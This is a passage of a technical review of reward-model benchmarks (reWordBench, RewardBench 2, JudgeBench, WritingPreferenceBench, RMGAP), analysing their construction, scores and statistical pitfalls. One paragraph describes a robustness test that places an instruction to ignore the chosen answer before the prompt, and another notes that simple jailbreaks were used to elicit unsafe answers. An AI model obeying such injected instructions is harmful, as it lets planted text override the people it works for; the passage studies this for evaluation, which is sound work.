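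Paraphrasing is closer to normal use, but it can change the quality of an answer or even the question. If a prompt asks what an unusual phrase means, it may no longer make sense once that phrase is reworded. The other automatic rewrites carry a similar risk. In the paper's examples, translation turns the instruction "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into a statement that begins "It names", and speech recognition turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". Wu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found them reasonable, but they didn't report how accurately people rank the changed pairs.

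The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy dropped from 90.5% to 75.0% on paraphrased pairs. According to the label noise formula, changed rankings could explain the whole drop only if paraphrasing made the better answer the worse one in about 19% of pairs, or made the two equally good in about 38%. Some pairs probably did lose their original ranking, but changes on that scale should have been visible in the manual checks. At least part of the drop therefore likely comes from the reward model.

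Reward models don't always do badly on paraphrases. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. To check its data, it used a language model to reword every answer and found that the reward models' preferences persisted. It left the prompts unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues reworded them too.

### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

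Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models more robust by training them to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each answer has its own ratings, so their loss compares scores with ratings instead of comparing two answers. With h for the rating and ỹ for a paraphrase of answer y, it is

Loss = average of [(r(x, y) − h)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²]

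The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and α controls how much this counts. In the main experiments α is 10. (HelpSteer2 rates each answer on five scales, which the researchers combine into one score when they use the model.)

The table compares this model with one trained without the penalty. Each cell gives accuracy on the original pairs, then on the changed pairs.

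| RewardBench section | Standard training | With the penalty | Fall, standard | Fall, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 | 15.8 |

Wu and colleagues highlight in their abstract that the penalty roughly halves the fall in accuracy on Chat Hard. However, accuracy on the changed pairs rose by only 3.6 points, from 54.1% to 57.7%. More than half of the reduction in the fall came from the penalised model scoring 4.2 points lower on the original pairs. On Safety, the fall shrank by more than a third, even though the penalised model was less accurate on both the original and the changed pairs. Wu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 doesn't specifically cover safety.

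The lower starting scores may not all be real losses, because part of the standard model's original accuracy may have come from shortcuts. Wu and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on the changed pairs as the better measure of quality. The penalty raised that accuracy by three to four points on three of the four sections.

The penalty works much better against some changes than others. When the chosen answer appeared before the prompt with an instruction to ignore that answer, the standard model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. The penalised model's fell from 82.6% to 65.8%, and doubling α to 20 raised the 65.8% to 72.0%. The penalty improved accuracy on the changed pairs far more than it reduced accuracy on the original pairs, even though the training data contained no examples of this change.

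Oddly, the penalty barely helped with paraphrases on Chat Hard, where accuracy fell by 6.4 points with it and 6.6 without it. Many of the remaining errors may occur where paraphrasing changed the meaning, which would justify a different ranking. Another possible reason is that the penalty applied only to paraphrased answers, while the test also rewords the prompts.

Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training answers, with the same ratings as the originals, gave 54.6% on the changed Chat Hard pairs. The penalty therefore seems to help more than the extra data.

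Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers and to select training data for a policy. LLM judges preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. When they kept only comparisons in which the two answers differed by at most three tokens, the penalised model's win rates ranged from 47 to 58%. Each of these rates comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so several are consistent with no difference between the models.

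### Robustness and sensitivity

A reward model is robust if harmless changes don't alter its ranking, and sensitive if its scores change in response to changes that matter, such as an inserted error. Training for robustness alone could reduce sensitivity, because a model that gave every answer the same score would receive no penalty on paraphrases. Only the rating term in the loss prevents this.

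A reward model can be accurate without being stable under harmless changes, and vice versa. *Reward Under Attack* tested models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested reward models that process images as well as text. Some were accurate on average but gave different verdicts when the instruction was reworded, while others were stable but systematically wrong. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train for both properties at once and report better results on reWordBench.

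The fall in accuracy is only a partial measure of robustness. If a change flips ten of a model's rankings from correct to wrong and ten others from wrong to correct, the model's accuracy stays the same. Scores can also shift a great deal without changing any ranking, which Wu and colleagues warn could make reinforcement learning unstable.

Accuracy after the change is a better test of both properties together if the change treats both answers alike and leaves the labels correct. Minifying code meets these conditions well, and it removes the readable variable names that might help a reward model recognise good code. Eight of the ten open models still ranked more than 85% of the minified pairs correctly, though the two programs in a pair often differ by only a token or two.

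## RewardBench 2: new prompts and four answers to choose from

reWordBench altered RewardBench's pairs but kept most of its prompts, which had been public since 2024 and largely came from existing evaluations. Malik and colleagues, whose team includes several of RewardBench's developers, released a successor in June 2025 with mostly new prompts. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the original. (The conference's own site lists the paper as *RewardEval*.) But RewardBench 2 changed the prompts, the skills tested and the number of answers all at once, so the fall alone doesn't show that the content is harder.

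### How the team made the six subsets

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users, obtained through the WildChat project. The paper found no overlap between the benchmark's prompts and twenty widely used tests of language models. Any shared prompts would have made the benchmark look better at predicting results on those tests than it is.

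In five of the six subsets, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The answers come from human writers and 20 language models. RewardBench 2 uses many models partly because reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model.

- Factuality (475 prompts): Models answered normally or under instructions to make subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four. The team dropped the sets on which they disagreed, about 30%. One wrong answer about cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus".
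- Precise Instruction Following (160): The team added a constraint to each prompt, such as using an emoji at the end of every sentence, and checked the answers with a program. The same model wrote all four answers to a prompt, so that the wrong ones would otherwise be about as good as the right one.
- Math (183): Eight models answered each problem five times, and the most common result became the reference. A small language model graded the answers against it, and the team then checked every example by hand.
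- Safety (450): The prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when chatbots should decline a request. The right answer declines, at least in part, and the three wrong ones comply. Most recent models declined correctly, so the team also used weaker or deliberately unsafe models and simple jailbreaks to get wrong answers.
- Focus (495): A language model changed each prompt slightly, and answers to the changed prompts became the wrong answers. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers discuss later diplomacy, environmental damage and American public opinion. The team checked the method but not every example.
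- Ties (102): The team wrote questions that have several equally good answers, with some help from AI models.

In RewardBench 2's Safety subset, the correct answer is always a refusal, so a reward model that favoured refusals everywhere could score close to 100%. The original benchmark avoided this weakness by including harmless prompts.

### Scoring questions with several right answers

The example for Ties is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The Ties score depends on both whether the reward model scores every right answer higher than every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

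Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 6, the other six colours scores from 4 to 6, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, "brown", a score of 3. The model passes the first check, but it fails the second because the right answers span two points and the lowest of them is only one point above "brown". The second check penalises strong preferences between equally correct answers.

Random guessing scores 25% in the other five subsets but far less on the first check in Ties. If a question has seven right answers and three wrong ones, a random order ranks all the right ones above the wrong ones about once in 120 tries. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so one Ties question counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

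### Scores by subset

The table shows eight of the 25 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. Three of the eight are LLM judges. The subsets are ordered from hardest to easiest for these eight models. The team tested each judge in two ways, asking it either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer from 1 to 10, and reported the better result.

| Model | Precise IF | Math | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety | Average |
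|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 55.3% | 81.1% | 65.7% | 83.4% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 69.9% | 78.5% | 83.2% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 76.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 90.3% | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 41.9% | 74.9% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3% | 70.5% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 75.8% |
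| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 62.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 73.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 41.9% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 76.6% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 33.1% | 62.3% | 56.8% | 78.2% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 64.9% |

All 25 models scored more than twice the chance level on Factuality, Math, Safety and Focus. On Precise Instruction Following, 23 of them scored between 33% and 47%. With 160 prompts, the standard error is about four points, so many of the differences within that range could be noise. A score of 40% is still clearly better than guessing, and corresponds to ordering about 64% of pairs correctly if the noise in each answer's score is independent.

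The judges' Factuality scores are surprisingly low given how the team made the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the right answer in every example that passed the filter, yet it scored only 73.3% as a judge. GPT-4o, which had originally sorted the answers, scored 56.8%. When building the subset, the team asked both models specifically about accuracy, whereas a judge has to choose the better answer overall. Both models may find many of the errors but give them too little weight, as GPT-4 did on LLMBar. Their verdicts may also vary between runs, in which case some of the labels are doubtful.

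As on the original RewardBench, models with similar averages can score very differently on individual subsets. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, on two preference datasets. The best model trained on the institute's own Tulu data averaged 63.5% overall, with 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus. The best model trained on Skywork data averaged 66.7%, with 62.9% on Factuality and 93.7% on Focus.

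### Newer results

The scores in the table date from mid-2025, and the best models have since improved. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following. The latter corresponds to about 83% on pairs, so a reward model with a scoring layer can learn to check such constraints fairly well. In its June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* lists this model ahead of its own 122-billion-parameter judge, which scored 82.9%. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also claims state-of-the-art results on RewardBench 2, using an LLM judge that writes new criteria for each pair of answers.

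Some researchers doubt the Skywork scores because the developers haven't released the training data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) used knowledge questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench, to test for overfitting. Each question includes an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, which shouldn't affect which answer is right. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points for a variant trained on 40 million pairs, but by only 4.6 points for the model that scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, similar to the drop for older Skywork models. The test therefore gives no special reason to distrust the 84.1%, although it can't rule out overlap with RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2's data has been public since June 2025, so its prompts aren't necessarily new to models trained later.

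### How much four answers lower the score

Suppose a reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 90%. On a prompt with one correct answer and three wrong ones, it has to score the correct answer above all three. If the three comparisons were independent, it would do so 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. Accuracy would fall by 17 points, most of the reported 20-point drop, with no change in the model or in the difficulty of each comparison.

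The real effect of the format is smaller, because the three comparisons are not independent. They all use the same score for the right answer, so a score that is too low makes all three harder to win. If each answer's score has equal and independent noise, this alone raises the 72.9% to about 78%. Variation in difficulty between prompts also reduces the effect. A model that wins every comparison on 80% of prompts and half its comparisons on the rest also has 90% pairwise accuracy, but it gets 82.5% of prompts right with four answers.

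Wrong answers to the same prompt can also share a mistake. In the paper's example from Math, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three wrong answers call it obtuse. A reward model that misses the mistake in one answer will probably miss it in the others. In the extreme case, where a model gets all three comparisons right or all three wrong, its accuracy stays at 90%.

Some evidence suggests that this correlation is strong in practice. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ordered 68% of pairs correctly and picked the best report in 67% of the sets of four. If its comparisons were independent, the second figure would be 32%. But the pairs and the sets of four are different items, and with only 33 sets, the 67% has a standard error of about eight points.

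The cleanest way to remove the effect of the format is to score RewardBench 2 as three separate pairs per prompt. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes this procedure for LLM judges, and *RMGAP* (2026) reports both kinds of accuracy on its own test items. The difference between a model's two scores on the same items is the effect of the format, and the remaining difference from RewardBench comes from the new material. A Stanford database publishes item-level RewardBench 2 results for 188 models and judges. However, it records only whether the right answer came first or tied for first, so it can't be used to calculate pairwise accuracy, which requires the scores of all four answers.

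To separate the effect of new prompts from that of harder content, researchers would have to apply one construction method to old and new prompts and use the same number of answers for both. The Focus subset allows a rough comparison because it follows LLMBar's approach. ArmoRM scored 77.2% on LLMBar's GPTInst pairs and 76.6% on Focus, where it had to score the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. If the noise in each answer's score is independent, 76.6% on Focus corresponds to about 89% on pairs. Focus therefore seems easier than the GPTInst pairs despite its new prompts, probably because Zeng and colleagues kept only those that ChatGPT tended to get wrong.

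### Did developers tune their models to the first version?

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions correlate less for outside models than for the ones they trained. They read this as possible "metric capture", meaning that outside developers had fitted their models to version 1. They didn't adapt the new benchmark to their own models, which they had tuned for performance in use or trained to explore different settings. But they used RewardBench 2 scores to help decide how many passes to make through the training data, which may have raised their models' scores slightly.

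The size of each model's fall can also be compared with a prediction. The next table lists the score with four answers predicted from each model's RewardBench score, first assuming independent comparisons and then assuming independent noise in each answer's score. The RewardBench score for INF-ORM comes from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork's from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), and ArmoRM's from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). Malik and colleagues trained the models in the last three rows.

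| Model | RewardBench | Predicted, independent comparisons | Predicted, independent noise | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0% | 86% | 88% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 83% | 86% | 75.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8% | 75% | 80% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 88.9% | 70% | 76% | 72.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, both datasets | 85.9% | 63% | 71% | 68.0% |
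| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data | 78.8% | 49% | 59% | 60.0% |

The format could explain nearly all of the drop for the team's own three models. It can't fully explain the drop for the outside models, which score 10 to 13 points below the prediction that assumes independent noise and 7 to 9 points below the harsher prediction.

Tuning to version 1 would produce this pattern, and there is direct evidence that some training data overlapped with that benchmark. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert) reports that 673 of the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, including 233 of the 447 mathematics problems, share a run of at least seven words with prompts in the first Skywork preference dataset. He describes the overlap as unintentional and traces it to prompts that a Llama model had generated, perhaps after seeing them in its own training. The overlap may have affected several leading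 models, since INF-ORM's training data is related to Skywork's. The search compared only prompts, so a model that had seen a question in training may not have seen the two answers it had to rank.

The pattern also has explanations that don't involve tuning. No subset of the original RewardBench is as uniformly hard as Precise Instruction Following, where strong and mediocre models alike score about 40%. A subset like that lowers the strongest models' averages the most. If INF-ORM had scored the predicted 88% on it, its average would have been about 84%, and its shortfall would have been four points instead of twelve. Some models that nobody tuned to version 1 also fall short of the prediction. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% as a judge on RewardBench and 57.0% on RewardBench 2 without Ties, about eight points below the prediction based on independent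 noise. Among the models Malik and colleagues trained, two that used only Skywork data fell short by seven or eight points, but so did one that used only Tulu data.

The lower correlation is weaker evidence, because correlations shrink when the models being compared have similar scores. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores for 17 of their own models. Those models score from 22% to 89% on RewardBench, and three are very weak, including some trained on deliberately reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.90. Among the six models above 85% on RewardBench, it is only 0.58. The leading outside models have RewardBench scores about as close together as those six, so we should expect a low correlation even if nobody tuned for the benchmark. The outside models also differ more in design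 and training data than the team's own, which share one training library and two datasets.

The overlap is a good reason to distrust small leads on version 1, but neither the correlation nor the extra fall shows how many points the overlap added. Rescoring the same models on RewardBench without the 673 matching prompts would test this more directly, if the remaining prompts are about as difficult as the ones removed.

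## JudgeBench, writing preferences and RMGAP: tests without an obvious quality gap

Many of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 came from weaker models or from models told to make mistakes. Three other benchmarks remove such easy differences. JudgeBench pairs a right and a wrong answer that one model gave to the same hard question. WritingPreferenceBench uses pairs of stories, poems and other texts in which neither text has obvious errors. In RMGAP, each answer is the best one for some prompt, so none is worse overall. Many reward models score between 50% and 70% on all three, but for different reasons.

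### JudgeBench: two attempts by the same model

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that can't answer a question reliably will probably also have trouble telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o attempt questions with known answers several times, and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Because one model wrote both answers, their style is similar. They are also about the same length, with right answers averaging 562 tokens and wrong ones 561.

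The 350 pairs fall into four categories:

- Knowledge (154 pairs): college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from the MMLU-Pro dataset
- Reasoning (98): logic puzzles and similar problems from LiveBench
- Mathematics (56): competition problems, also from LiveBench
- Coding (42): programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench

An LLM judge reads both answers together, so its verdict can depend on which comes first. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A pair counts as correct if both verdicts favour the right answer, or if one does and the other is a tie. Contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that picked an answer at random each time would therefore score 25% instead of the usual 50%, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%.

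Tan and colleagues compare the judges with a chance level of 50% and describe GPT-4o as little better than guessing. But with the simplest prompt it scored 50.9%, about twice the 25% that coin tosses would get.

The rule also affects JudgeBench's finding that reward models generally outperform LLM judges. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3%. An LLM judge that the same developer built on the same base model scored 53.4%, but it contradicted itself on another 18.9% of pairs. It was right in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so its average accuracy for a single order was 62.9%. The nine-point gap therefore comes entirely from the penalty for contradictions. That penalty may be fair, since a verdict that depends on the order of the answers is of little use. Reward models rarely have this problem. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the answers changed a generative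 judge's verdict on 22% of items and a reward model's on 0.2%.

### Judges that reason before they decide

The table compares scoring models with LLM judges on JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and users can set how much effort it spends. The last three rows come from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who trained a scoring model and a reasoning reward model on the same English preference pairs. The reasoning model writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

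| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scoring) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort (judge) | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort (judge) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| NVIDIA scoring model | 70.8% | 76.5% | 82.1% | 66.7% | 73.7% |
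| NVIDIA reasoning model | 67.5% | 71.4% | 83.9% | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| NVIDIA reasoning model, 32 votes | 66.9% | 79.6% | 92.9% | 88.1% | 77.1% |

The clearest evidence that reasoning helps is the ten-point difference between low and high effort, because the underlying model is the same. Most of the gain is on reasoning and coding problems, where more steps can settle the question. Scores on knowledge questions improved by less than five points, since extra reasoning can't always supply a missing fact, such as which jaw muscle is responsible for a movement.

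Wang and colleagues cite the 64.3% in the first row as the best score of any reward model before theirs. Their scoring model, which writes no reasoning, scored 73.7%. Their reasoning model got 257 pairs right overall, compared with 258 for the scoring model, but it got 36 of the 42 coding pairs right, compared with 28. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models started from different bases and the scoring model has 70 billion parameters while the reasoning model has 49 billion.

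Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the reasoning model on all their data, including other languages. It scored 75.1%, and 78.6% when they averaged the scores from 32 critiques. They estimate that one critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as one score. Using 32 critiques per answer would be hard to justify in RLHF, where the reward model has to score very many answers.

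More preference data about code did not produce the same gain in coding. A scoring model trained only on NVIDIA's code preferences got 54.8% of the coding pairs right, close to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their annotators also considered comments and coding style, while only correctness counts in JudgeBench.

Scores from 2026 are hard to compare with these. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports plain accuracy separately from a "stable" accuracy that accounts for order. It also finds that specially trained LLM judges don't consistently beat general-purpose models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses a smaller set of JudgeBench pairs and limits how much the judge can write. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still puts top reward models at about 64%, although NVIDIA's scoring model had scored nine points higher the year before.

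High scores on the knowledge pairs may also reflect overfitting. Zhilin Wang tested for this using the same questions, and one Skywork-Reward-V2 variant did badly.

### Creative writing without plain errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Two writing instructors drafted outlines for tasks in 51 categories, from fairy tales to product reviews, and a language model expanded them into full prompts. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

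Eleven trained annotators rated the remaining responses from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses did not differ significantly in length or any other confounding factor.

They tested four classifier reward models and three from the RM-R1 series, which write out their reasoning before choosing.

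| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

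Ying and colleagues contrast 52.7% for classifiers with 81.8% for reasoning models, and conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. But 52.7% is the average of four classifiers over both languages, while 81.8% is the best reasoning model's score in its better language. The reasoning models average 64.6% over both languages, so the gap is 12 points instead of 29.

The other results also weaken the case that reasoning helps. RM-Mistral-7B, a classifier, matched the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in English. The 14 general-purpose LLM judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reason did not consistently score higher than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without a reasoning mode, scored 68.7%. Something other than reasoning must explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so well, perhaps its base model or training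 data.

The classifier average is also unreliable. AceMath-7B was built to score mathematics solutions, so its low score is weak evidence about general-purpose reward models. Its English results are also identical to those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres. Unrelated models would hardly ever match so closely, so at least one row probably contains a copying error.

### The spread across genres

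Accuracy varies widely between genres, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that the models rely on superficial rules for each genre. Their abstract gives a range from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where the published percentages mostly fit a set of only 11 pairs. If so, the range runs from 2 correct pairs to 9. A model that guessed would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 7% of the time, so with many models and genres we should expect a few such results by chance.

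English scriptwriting is better evidence, even though it seems to have only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50%, and three of them got only 4 pairs right. A judge guessing at random would get 4 or fewer right about once in 770 attempts. These judges probably share a preference for something in scripts that the annotators disliked. RM-Mistral-7B got 18 of the same 23 pairs right, so the labels aren't simply arbitrary.

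### Does only subjective quality differ?

The pairs were only loosely matched for length. In English, the chosen responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that difference, but the medians also differ, at about 962 and 792 words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, also describes them as length-matched. A preference for longer text would probably raise accuracy on these pairs, so it can't easily explain the classifiers' low scores, though it might explain part of the 81.8%.

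Some rejected responses may also have objective flaws. Under the rating guide, a text that scores 1 may use awkward words, follow a rigid template or even be in the wrong language, and the median rejected response in Chinese scores 1. Such flaws should make the pairs easier, which makes near-chance accuracy on them more surprising.

The annotators also had clear preferences within these pairs. On the English pairs, they gave the chosen responses an average score of 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed, and some of those differences will have been rating errors.

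### RMGAP: a prompt for every answer

*RMGAP* tests whether reward models account for the fact that people who ask the same question may want different kinds of answers. It starts with ordinary prompts about chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Language models wrote four answers to each prompt, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each dimension has five levels, and any two answers to a prompt must be at least eight levels apart in total.

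A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that answer would be the most suitable. For an original prompt about armed robbery, a short, formal definition became the right answer for someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation became the right one for someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so every set of four answers has 12 prompts. The benchmark contains 1,097 such sets.

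A reward model that ranks the answers the same way under every prompt can't beat chance on this test. For any two answers, A and B, A should score higher under A's prompt and B should score higher under B's prompt. A model that prefers A both times gets one comparison right and one wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%, whichever answers it prefers. It also picks the same answer out of four under every prompt, so it picks the best one exactly 25% of the time.

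The same reasoning gives an exact meaning to other scores. Let R be the share of answer pairs that a model orders correctly under both prompts, and W the share that it orders wrongly under both. Without ties,

Pairwise accuracy = 50% + (R − W)/2

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, so its R is 40 percentage points larger than its W. This means its ranking of the two answers changed correctly with the prompt for at least 40% of answer pairs and stayed the same for at most 60%.

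| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scoring) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers (judge) | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four answers (judge) | 67.8% | 46.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scoring) | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO (implicit reward) | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (scoring) | 50.0% | 25.2% |
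| Llama 3.1 8B, rates each from 1 to 10 (judge) | 30.0% | 9.6% |

If the noise in each answer's score is independent, a reward model with 70% accuracy on pairs would be right about 47% of the time with four answers. Low best-of-four scores therefore don't necessarily show a separate difficulty, although the RMGAP paper treats them as one.

The 30% in the last row probably comes from ties rather than an opposed shortcut. A judge that rates answers with whole numbers will often give two answers the same rating, and ties count as errors.

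The scoring models do comparatively well here. An 8-billion-parameter reward model matches a 235-billion-parameter judge and ranks answers much more consistently. It put the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the judge. Part of that difference may come from answer order rather than wording, because the developers also shuffled the answers shown to the judge. Any change in the ranking counts as inconsistent, even if the top answer stays the same.

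### What accuracy near 50% means

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on JudgeBench, 52 to 53% on the writing pairs and 65% on RMGAP, but these benchmarks don't all measure the same ability.

On JudgeBench, a low score often means that the model can't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues had four language models answer the questions directly and compared the results with the same models' accuracy as judges. Three of the four scored nearly the same on both tasks, such as 64.6% and 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seeing the right answer may not help a judge, because a model that gets a question wrong may well reach the same wrong result as one of the two answers and then prefer that answer.

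Coding doesn't fit this explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly, so it often failed to recognise a working program for a problem it could solve. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern in mathematics, solving 58.9% of the problems but judging 75.0% of the pairs correctly. Scoring models can't work through a solution, and four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested got exactly 21 of the 42 coding pairs right.

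For writing, a score near 50% could mean that the labels are arbitrary, that readers have no common standard, or that readers share a standard the model lacks. The best model's score of 81.8% is evidence against arbitrary labels. If its errors are independent of the annotators', at most 18% of the English labels can be wrong. The score can't rule out that readers have no common standard, because only four people rated the English texts. A model could learn what those four liked, or share a preference with them for longer pieces, without matching the taste of readers in general. New raters would have to judge the same pairs to settle this.

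A score of 50% on RMGAP shows that a model's ranking doesn't follow the prompt, but it doesn't show why. A model with fixed preferences would give the same ranking for all three wordings every time, while one that ranked at random would do so once in 576 times. RM-Mistral-7B is the only scoring model at chance level, and one scoring model kept its ranking just 0.6% of the time. These are probably the same model. If so, its scores were close to random, which suggests a technical fault more than fixed preferences. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on English writing.

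### Labels that language models helped to make

JudgeBench depends least on language models for its labels, because the source datasets supply the right answers. A program compared each response's final result with the known answer, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the response again. The two checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro responses, and Tan and colleagues discarded the rest. One discarded response had chosen the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". The labels cover only the final result, so a response with faulty reasoning can count as correct if it ends with the right letter. In coding, o3-mini got a perfect score, so it is unlikely that many labels are wrong.

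GPT-4o wrote all the answers, which puts it at a disadvantage as a judge. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general. A judge's JudgeBench score therefore depends partly on whether it resembles the model that wrote the answers.

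In WritingPreferenceBench, language models wrote the texts and people chose between them. The benchmark requires two of three annotators to agree, but if each annotator has to prefer one text or the other, two will always agree, even if they choose at random. The minimum difference in scores is therefore the main filter for doubtful pairs.

Language models wrote both the answers and the prompts in RMGAP. They wrote each prompt to favour one answer, which is labelled as correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen model rated how well each prompt favoured its intended answer, and GPT-5.1 decided when they disagreed. A set of four prompts could pass on its average rating, so one weak prompt could get through. The developers also inspected a random 20% of the data by hand.

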